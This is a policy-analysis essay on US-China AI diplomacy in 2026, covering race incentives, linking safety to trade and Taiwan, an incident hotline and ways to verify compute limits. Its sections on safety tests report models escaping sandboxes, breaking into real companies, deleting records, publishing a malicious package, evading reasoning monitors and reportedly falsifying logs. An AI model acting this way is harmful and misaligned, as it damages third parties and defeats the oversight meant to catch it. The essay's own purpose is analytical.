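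Such clauses can be reasonably defended on the grounds that a careful company that stops alone may lose customers and influence to a careless one without removing the danger. But the clauses also let a company's standards fall to those of its least careful serious rival, and two companies could each cite the other as the reason for lowering their standards. Anthropic's 2026 policy closely follows the logic of the race model, since it makes caution depend on being ahead. When several companies are nearly level, each can reasonably say that it is not the leader, so none has to wait.

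The US government has also made it harder for AI companies to keep safety limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused on safety grounds to lift some limits on military use of its models, and the Defense Department stopped using the models. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

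### Can a promoter be a regulator?

If competition keeps companies from waiting for one another, a government could make them all wait. But the US government also promotes American AI abroad, owns part of Intel and collects a tariff on chips bound for China.

The tariff is probably the weakest of these conflicts of interest. It raised perhaps $600 million in Nvidia's latest quarter, a trivial sum for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. The government's stake in Intel gives it a reason to want more demand for chips, but no direct interest in the release of a particular model, because Intel does not train frontier models. Promotion is a more serious problem, because an administration that has staked its reputation on winning the AI race will find it hard to order the leading companies to slow down.

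Trump has preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, three days after his remark about brakes, he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks developers to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He was also considering a ten-member safety committee but did not say what powers it would have (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

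The United States has dealt with conflicts between an agency's commercial and safety duties before. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and created a separate safety regulator. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their rigs. The government broke it up only after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. In AI, the Commerce Department runs both the export programme and CAISI, the body that tests models for danger.

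A government that promotes an industry can still restrain it if its leaders want to. China's government is even more closely tied to its industry than the American government is, through subsidies and shareholdings, yet in 2020 its regulators stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was to begin. In the United States, the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's best models for 18 days in June, and BIS issued the remote-access rule although it could reduce American chipmakers' sales. But those measures restricted the use of a technology, mainly by foreigners, and left American developers free to build as fast as they liked. Trump has said that he does not want to slow AI down.

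### The missile gap

Leaders can also race because they misjudge how far ahead a rival is. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. US intelligence warned in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which stood to receive many of the missiles the United States built in response, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

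The missile gap was in America's favour. An intelligence estimate of September 1961, made with the help of satellite photographs, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and even that was too high. The false belief that the United States was behind had helped to start an American build-up, but the Kennedy administration continued it after learning that the country was ahead, and it led to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness, and the Soviet Union later built a huge long-range force.

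The race for the atomic bomb had begun with a similar mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations, but uncertainty about Germany's progress was a reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials afraid of falling behind a rival in AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

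The parallel with the missile gap is not exact, because Washington believes it is ahead in AI. But American companies have encouraged the fear of losing. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities, and that some of its promoters, like the Air Force in the 1950s, want government money.

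Beijing could overestimate American AI. Chinese officials know that American companies have stronger models than they have released, but not how much stronger, and may prepare for a greater threat than exists. During the Cold War, satellites eventually showed that the Soviet missile lead Americans feared did not exist, because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Analysts can roughly estimate how much compute a data centre contains from a photograph, but not how capable its models are or whether their developers can control them.

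## Should AI safety be tied to trade?

The US and Chinese governments know little about each other's most dangerous models, but each knows fairly well what the other wants from trade. Either could therefore offer concessions such as lower tariffs or more chips in return for precautions such as safety tests. Governments have made such bargains on other subjects, and scholars have argued since the 1970s about when they work.

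### Packages that help and packages that hurt

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, gave two reasons why governments link issues. The first is that a government with a strong position on one issue wants to use it to gain on another, which was the case for most of the well-known proposals of the time. The second is mutual gain, where each government gives up something the other values more.

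An invented example shows how this could work for AI. Under a safety deal, outside inspectors would test each country's strongest models before release. The United States values this deal at 3, while China values it at −1 because inspections would delay its companies as they try to catch up. A trade deal that lowers American tariffs is worth 3 to China and −1 to the United States. Having no deal is worth 0 to each government, and each refuses anything it values below that.

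| Invented example | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety deal alone | +3 | −1 |
| Trade deal alone | −1 | +3 |
| Safety and trade together | +2 | +2 |
| Safety, trade and a chip settlement | −2 | +5 |

China would reject the safety deal alone and the United States would reject the trade deal alone, but both countries would accept the two deals together. The last row adds a chip settlement worth 3 to China and −4 to the United States, which would then refuse the whole package. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue can create room for agreement but can also shrink or destroy it. Real negotiators also have to guess how much each item is worth to the other side.

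A second invented example concerns delay. Suppose a safety deal has a 60 per cent chance of success on its own, and a chip settlement has a 30 per cent chance. If the safety deal must wait for the chip settlement, and the two chances are independent, the chance of getting a safety deal is:

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

In practice the chances might not be independent, because a chip settlement could create goodwill. But even if a settlement made the safety deal certain, the overall chance of a safety deal would be only 30 per cent, half of what it was without the link. To make up the difference, the link would also have to double the chance of a chip settlement.

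The two examples lead to opposite advice because the safety deals differ. In the first, China would never accept the inspections on their own, so a package with even a small chance of success is an improvement. In the second, both sides already want the deal, so a condition mostly adds another way for it to fail. A limit on training is closer to the first example, and the incident channel, which requires little of either side, is closer to the second.

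Linking AI safety to trade can also harm trade. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) explained in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that linkage may persuade more countries to help with a shared problem, such as pollution, while reducing cooperation on the economic issue linked to it. If lower tariffs depended on AI safety, a dispute over an AI model could raise them again.

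### Negotiating at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with a foreign counterpart at one level and with legislators, officials and interest groups at the other. Putnam used "win-set" to mean the set of agreements that a country's domestic side would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

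An agreement also fails if the people at home who must carry it out refuse. This can happen without a vote, and in countries that are not democracies. Trump approved H200 sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but officials in Beijing let in only a few.

Putnam's main example of successful linkage is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to grow faster, and the United States promised to end controls on domestic oil prices. Each leader faced strong opposition at home, but a minority in each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. American officials invited other governments to press Washington harder on oil. The package strengthened these minorities, and the three governments carried out nearly all of it.

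Supporters of linking AI safety to trade would need similar allies. Many American researchers and some members of Congress want limits on AI development, so a Chinese offer might help them, but it might also discredit them with colleagues who think any limit would help China. The governments at Bonn were allied with one another, which made foreign pressure easier to accept.

Putnam also distinguished cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a government cannot deliver what it promised. One of his examples is the Japanese prime minister Eisaku Sato, who could not keep a promise to President Richard Nixon in a dispute over textile exports. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) recounts that Nixon eventually won limits on those exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. But Nixon refused when American officials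 and others wanted to use security in the same way against Taiwanese textiles.

Musgrave found mixed evidence on whether linkage works. Studies of trade organisations suggest that linkage helped open farm markets, while a study of government debt found little sign that creditors force repayment by threatening trade. He concluded that a president's power to keep issues separate may matter more than the power to link them. However, his American cases involve allies and other friendly governments, and China is much better able than they are to insist on a link of its own.

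### Talks that stopped over Taiwan

China cancelled three sets of military talks on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. One set was meant to prevent accidents at sea. China also suspended climate talks and four kinds of cooperation on crime and migration, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). American officials complained that stopping the climate talks punished the world rather than the United States. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, replied that it was a legitimate response to Pelosi's visit.

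The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2022, but the two leaders did not agree to restore the military talks until a year later. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, since governments are most likely to need it when relations are bad.

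In July 2024 China put off further talks on nuclear arms control, after a single round the previous November. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. In June the United States had approved a $360 million sale of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking. The US State Department said China's decision increased the risk of an arms race.

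Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the arms control talks. Kulacki (2024) pointed out in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* that Lin had also mentioned other American behaviour, and that the first round had disappointed both sides. A government gives up little when it stops talks that have produced nothing it needs. The SI Dialogue is vulnerable for the same reason, at least until Beijing has received a useful warning through the incident channel.

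At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Chinese officials made progress on AI safety conditional on looser chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The United States has also linked separate issues. In 2025, Lutnick described H20 chip sales as part of a deal over magnets.

### Chips and the AI talks of 2026

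In September 2026, Beijing did not repeat the demand it had made in Geneva. After the AI talks in New York, Trade Representative Greer said that export controls had not been on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Later that week he said the United States had also kept national security controls "off the table" in the trade talks. China's published list of summit results did not mention the controls either.

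Kyle Chan of Brookings said in a South China Morning Post article carried by The Korea Times that Beijing had become more confident in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to win nearly 80 per cent of China's market for AI servers this year, and the foreign share to fall from 34 to 21 per cent. These figures are weak evidence that China no longer needs American chips, because Beijing has kept many of them out. Paul Triolo suggested that both governments were also avoiding the subject in public because neither could risk looking as if it had made a concession. Their silence in official statements therefore proves little, but Greer, who attended the AI talks, said that nobody had raised the controls there.

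Although AI and trade were separate subjects, the trade negotiators also took part in the AI talks, including Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Greer called setting up communication channels on AI a key challenge, because most governments have no AI department and it is unclear whom to contact when something goes wrong.

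Bessent also spent months pushing for tougher chip controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent planned to discuss AI safety in Shenzhen and to raise the Nvidia scandal with He on the same visit. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese officials to bring up the chip controls whatever the Americans said about the agenda.

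Trump weighed chip controls against his relationship with Xi. CNA cited American media reports that he had put off tougher limits before the Shenzhen summit. He told reporters that he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". A similar report had appeared in July 2025. According to Singh (2025), in *Tech curbs?*, the administration told BIS to hold back new controls to protect trade talks and secure a meeting with Xi.

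These reports describe delays, but none shows that Trump traded a chip control for a Chinese promise on AI safety. The remote-access rule also came out hours before he left for Asia. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* judged that the administration designed the rule to tighten weak controls without antagonising Beijing too much.

Beijing's response also suggests that it wants to keep the subjects separate for now. In September Triolo predicted that China would treat any new control as a breach of the truce and retaliate strongly by restricting its minerals. China did complain of a breach in November, but it extended the suspension of its mineral ban. Zhao Minghao saw this as keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg in an article carried by The Straits Times that Beijing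 was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options".

### Whom can Beijing deal with?

The remote-access rule divided Trump's cabinet. Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted it, while Lutnick's Commerce Department resisted, according to a CNN report summarised in Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*. Bessent also challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over Commerce's reluctance to act against Megaspeed. Trump said one of them wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up".

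Guo Shan thought this infighting had left Chinese officials unsure whom to deal with. If so, choosing the friendlier faction will not help them, because Bessent leads both the AI talks and the campaign for tighter chip controls. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing still sees Trump as a check on harder-line officials. Beijing may therefore prefer to settle disputes with him directly, but he cannot attend to every detail of a technical agreement.

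Putnam's theory explains why opposition at home can help a negotiator as well as weaken one. Bessent might get He Lifeng to settle for less by telling him that Congress would never accept a particular concession. But the same opposition makes Bessent's promises harder to believe. Guo said that after the Republicans lost Congress in November, Trump had less room to deliver what he promised.

The chip trade differs from the oil question at Bonn because opponents in Washington and Beijing can block the sales, even though Nvidia and Lutnick want to make them and Chinese companies want to buy. The MATCH Act would also prevent Trump from lifting some controls. A safety deal that depended on a chip concession could therefore collapse even if Trump and Xi both meant to keep it. Trump can set up an incident channel without asking Congress, which is a good reason not to make the channel wait for a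 chip settlement.

### Taiwan as part of the price

After his May summit with Xi, Trump said he was holding back arms sales to Taiwan and that his decision depended on China. He called the sales "a very good negotiating chip" (Fortune, *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)). The $14 billion package includes Patriot missiles and air-defence radar, and would be the largest American arms sale to the island. In September Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel Xi's visit to Washington if Trump approved the package (*Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026)). Trump had not approved it when he left for Shenzhen in November.

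Asian allies feared that Trump would weaken American support for Taiwan in return for an economic success, according to The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Feifei Hung of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Taiwan's fate increasingly depended on negotiations in which it took no part. A package can benefit both negotiators by leaving someone else worse off. The invented example above would not show that harm because it counts only American and Chinese gains.

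None of the published results of 2026 ties AI safety to Taiwan. But if Washington badly wanted a safety agreement, Beijing could ask for something on Taiwan in return, since Xi calls Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. The dispute has already put the SI Dialogue at risk, because Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue during a visit that Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel over Taiwan.

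Rubio told lawmakers in June that Chinese officials raise the arms sales but that Washington does not negotiate over them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* reported that limited manufacturing capacity may explain some delays, and that an earlier $11 billion package was going ahead. Factory limits can delay deliveries, but they do not explain why Trump has withheld an approval that he said depended on China.

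Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said in NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* that his government felt reassured by its contacts with Washington. He called Taiwan "structurally important" because of its part in AI. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argued that Trump could not reduce American support without endangering his plans for AI, which need Taiwanese chips. That dependence protects Taiwan better against abandonment than against smaller concessions, such as another delay in arms sales or a change in diplomatic wording. In September Xi urged Trump to say that the United States opposes Taiwanese independence. Washington usually says only that it does not support independence.

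### Linked, separate or side by side

The case for tying AI safety to trade is strongest for safety measures that burden one side more than the other, such as inspections or limits on training. Trade benefits could compensate the more burdened side, and the threat of losing them could discourage cheating. But each government would have to be willing to restart a trade war over a violation it might not be able to prove. Offering trade benefits in return for safety measures could also teach a government to withhold cooperation it would have offered without them.

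Keeping AI safety separate from trade suits measures that both governments want anyway, such as warnings about runaway AI agents. This works only if both governments keep the subjects apart, because either can link them on its own. Washington can leave chips off the agenda, but it cannot stop Beijing from suspending AI talks over chips or Taiwan. In 2024, the American delegation to the AI talks in Geneva included no trade officials, and the Chinese still raised the chip controls.

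Since September the two governments have followed a middle course, giving AI its own agenda but leaving it to the officials who handle trade. In his New York speech in November, Bessent discussed the SI Dialogue alongside tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment, The Straits Times reported. The AI talks therefore have negotiators whom their presidents trust, but a warning about an accident doesn't depend on soybean sales. The talks have already produced an agreement to set up an incident channel, which the Biden-era talks did not. The arrangement may not be the reason, though, because Mythos and China's progress in chips had also changed Beijing's interests since 2024.

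For the measures now under discussion, the middle course is better than formal linkage, but a tariff dispute that kept Bessent and He from meeting could also stop the AI talks. The governments could reduce that risk by giving the incident channel its own technical staff and using it regularly for minor incidents. A written promise to keep it open would help less, since China cancelled maritime safety meetings in 2022 even though they were held under a 1998 agreement.

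The remote-access rule was an early test of whether the AI talks could survive a chip dispute. China threatened countermeasures but did not announce an end to the dialogue. It is unclear, however, whether the session due in November took place. The truce's expiry on 10 January could be a harder test, because Bessent and He might have to discuss AI accidents while their governments raise tariffs on each other again.

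## Can rivals share safety knowledge and check promises?

If the AI talks survive the truce's expiry in January, the easiest job for Bessent and He is to finish the incident channel, because it only requires each government to send warnings and answer them. Exchanging tests for AI models is harder, because a good test can help a rival improve its models. Limiting what either country builds or does with AI is hardest, because each government would want proof that the other was complying.

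### Designing the incident channel

Neither government has defined an AI incident, and experts differ on what should prompt a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh limited the term "incident" to sudden events that endanger life or property and need "an urgent large-scale response".

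A low reporting threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, while a high one would miss quiet break-ins, which a government can easily mistake for spying. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the hotline proposed before the summit could also cover anything an AI system does that the other side might misread as an attack. The risk of misreading is a better test than damage alone because the hotline is meant to prevent misunderstandings.

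Neither government has announced which agency will use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The existing lines are poorly suited to the job. The two militaries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, and Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Elmgren and Koh propose giving the new channel to civilian agencies, the State Department and CAISI in the United States and the Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration in China.

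Agencies need to be paired in this way because none can do the job alone. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that CAISI understands the models but has no power over their release, while the security agencies have power but less experience testing models. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself.

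Elmgren and Koh recommend that callers disclose only technical facts, not intelligence or accusations. The receiver also needs to know that a message is genuine, especially now that software can imitate an official's voice. The two governments could exchange digital signing keys in person and send test messages every day. A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is true. The unpublished findings about current encryption are a reason to have a backup, such as calling the sender back on a known number.

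Governments can pass on only what companies tell them. In the United States, a few states require companies to report. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. California allows 15 days in most cases. These reports go to state offices, so the federal government would also need a way to get them quickly.

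### Tests that reached real companies

Most of the incidents that made a channel seem urgent began as safety tests. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but an error in test environments built by Irregular had left the models connected. Anthropic eventually found four cases in which its models had entered real systems, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

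Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies in May after a similar confusion over names. It guessed one password and found others in a public database, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. Google said the model stopped each time. OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face. VOA cites a Reuters count of nearly 700 agents, while Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* cites a CNBC report of more than 1,000.

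The UK's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Isolating every test from the internet would prevent many such incidents, but testers sometimes need the connection.

Developers were slow to notice the incidents. OpenAI took about a week to detect its agents' attack. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reported that Google heard about the May break-ins from Irregular in late July and did not make them public until journalists asked in September. Anthropic's first search, of some 141,000 test runs, missed a January case that it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A fast communication line between governments would have helped little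 in these cases until the developers knew they had something to report.

### Following one call

The Mythos 5 case from Anthropic's tests shows what a call might involve. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a website where programmers get most of their Python software. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find money for a phone number before it found a free email service that worked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database.

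If the security company had been in Shanghai, it might not have noticed the intrusion, since two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not. If it had noticed, its engineers would have seen a stranger using stolen credentials. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, and officials would have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Beijing might therefore have called first to ask about the incident, before Anthropic knew what its model had done.

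The American official who answered would have to find out whether a model was involved and, if so, whose it was. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the official would have to ask every large developer and its testing contractors. Washington might not know the answer for the first few days, and saying so would do little to calm Beijing.

Once Anthropic had found the run, Washington could send the package's name, the times and internet addresses involved, and a list of the stolen credentials. The Shanghai company could then change its passwords and look for other damage. Little of this would help China build a better hacking model, because Anthropic's models had used basic techniques. OpenAI's case would be harder, because a full explanation would describe an unknown software flaw that Chinese hackers could use until everyone fixed it.

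Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the story, because an intelligence service caught in a Chinese network could also blame a runaway AI model. Anthropic could offer the record of the run, which it later published anyway. But such records are not conclusive, and OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs to hide their activity. First explanations can also be wrong. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The first message should therefore describe what the model did, and a later one can explain why.

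In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings where officials could review such cases and agree on definitions. They would model the meetings partly on the maritime safety talks that China cancelled in 2022.

The two governments have publicly agreed only that a channel should exist. They have not announced whether it would cover a break-in like this one, who would take Beijing's question, what Washington could disclose, how officials would authenticate a message, or how soon developers would have to report a break-in to their own government.

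### Exchanging test methods

Bessent expects an exchange of test methods. Bucknall and colleagues warned that such an exchange could help a rival improve its models, because the rival could train on the tasks and copy the testers' techniques. The tasks in a cyber test can also reveal which abilities the testers consider dangerous, and the scores can reveal how strong a country's best models are.

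The US government already keeps some of this secret. Trump's order of June 2026 created a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Asia Society explains that publishing the thresholds used in that process could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. The Energy Department has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

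Secret testing can still produce methods that developers can share. The department and Anthropic developed a classifier, a program that identifies dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. Sharing it with Beijing would be a bigger step, but a classifier like this reveals less than the test questions do.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes access to American models. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it, but officials in Washington may see a request for access as an attempt to obtain American technology. Each country could instead test its own models and explain its methods, though neither could confirm the other's results.

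Lessons from failed tests are among the safest things to exchange. Flaws in Irregular's test environments affected models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and a Chinese laboratory could build environments with the same flaws. Anthropic found that monitors that read its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. A Chinese developer could use that finding to improve its monitoring without making its models better at hacking.

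Tests of restraint are also fairly safe to share. After the incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. A rival that trained on this exercise might make its model more restrained or merely make it look that way, so the two countries would need fresh versions of the test.

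### Why a promise may not hold

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A government may reject a deal it likes because it expects the other side to break its promise later, when it would benefit from doing so. No higher authority can force a powerful country to keep its word. The problem is worst when power is shifting, because a country that grows stronger may want to renegotiate.

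An invented example shows why the speed of detection matters. Two countries agree to stop training larger models for 24 months. Keeping the agreement is worth 2 a month to each. Secret training is worth 5 a month until the other side discovers it, after which the agreement collapses and the cheater gets nothing more. A country that complies gets 24 × 2 = 48, while one that cheats for *T* months before discovery gets 5*T*. Cheating therefore pays if:

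5*T* > 48, or *T* > 9.6 months

A cheater caught after six months gets 30, less than it would have gained by complying, while one caught after a year gets 60. If the secret project produced a lasting military advantage, even severe punishment might come too late, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. A check that took that long to uncover secret training in China would therefore be of little use to Washington. Beijing worries instead that American companies could secretly extend their lead during a pause.

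### What inspectors could see

Governments could combine several checks, each with different weaknesses.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | New chips leaving known factories | Smuggled or hidden chips | Partly in use for exports | Customers and stocks |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres and their rough capacity | Small sites and the purpose of the work | In use | Few, unless operators share power data |
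| Inspections | Chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites and work between visits | No US-China AI agreement provides for them | Site security and hardware |
| Devices that attest to workloads | What monitored chips are running | Unmonitored chips and successful tampering | Mostly experimental | Code and data, if badly designed |

Counting new chips is easier than finding old ones. ChinaTalk's range for China's compute in April 2026, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, shows how uncertain the starting point would be. Suppose the true figure were 2.8 million and inspectors found 95 per cent of it. The missing 5 per cent would equal 140,000 H100s. If they ran together for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform:

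140,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is roughly 100 times what DeepSeek used to train R1, so a count that seems nearly complete could still allow a very large secret project.

Satellites would help to close that gap. With their servers and cooling, 140,000 H100s would need around 200 megawatts, and a site of that size has cooling equipment and power connections that are hard to hide. The owner could spread the chips over many small sites, but training across them would be slower and harder. But a group of 750 H100s needs only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellites are therefore much better for checking a limit on the largest projects than for checking MIRI's proposed rule for groups of more than 16 chips.

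A photograph also cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Power readings may offer clues, because thousands of chips in a large training run often pause and restart together, making power use fall and rise. But operators can smooth out these swings with batteries, and a foreign government would need their cooperation to get detailed readings.

Software can check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip registered in Malaysia had not gone to Beijing, but not who was renting it. Chinese regulators already object to tracking in Nvidia's products.

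Inspectors on site could compare serial numbers with sales records and look for unregistered machines. They would learn less about the software, which staff could delete or move before a visit. Inspectors who visited more often would catch more, but they would also learn more about the site's defences, and either government might suspect foreign inspectors of preparing sabotage.

The most ambitious proposal is for chips to report on their own work. In attestation, a processor uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has a form of attestation, designed for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. In principle, a device could report only whether a job complied with an agreement, without revealing the model.

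Current versions are not secure enough for rivals to trust. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to obtain attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems in some cases, and used such keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which limits the danger for many cloud customers. Under an international agreement, however, the party suspected of cheating would have that access because it would own the data center.

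Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about the longer term in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They concluded that governments could eventually use six largely independent checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistle-blowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to break them. For now, the two governments could probably monitor a limit on building giant data centres, but could not reliably check what each other's chips were computing.

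### Humans in military decisions

None of these checks would show whether a person or a machine ordered a strike. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). But neither government has publicly said what counts as a "major" military operation or sufficient human involvement, or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*).

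An officer might send 200 drones to patrol a strait and attack any ship their software identifies as hostile. This would satisfy the narrower of Bessent's two descriptions, because a person launched the operation. The broader description, which covers "any military decisions", might forbid it, because software chose every target. An opponent would see the same drones firing the same weapons whether a person or software chose the targets. An army could also switch from human approval to automatic firing by changing the software, and only the government under suspicion would have records of the decision.

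The broader promise fails Fearon's test. Armed forces have a strong reason to break it in wartime, because an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. The other side might never be able to prove a violation. The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Without definitions, nobody can tell whether those plans conflict with what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed seven weeks later.

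The narrower promise is more believable because it requires less. Trump and Xi each have their own reasons to keep software from starting a war without them, so neither gains much by cheating. For the same reason, the promise may change little about how their armed forces behave.

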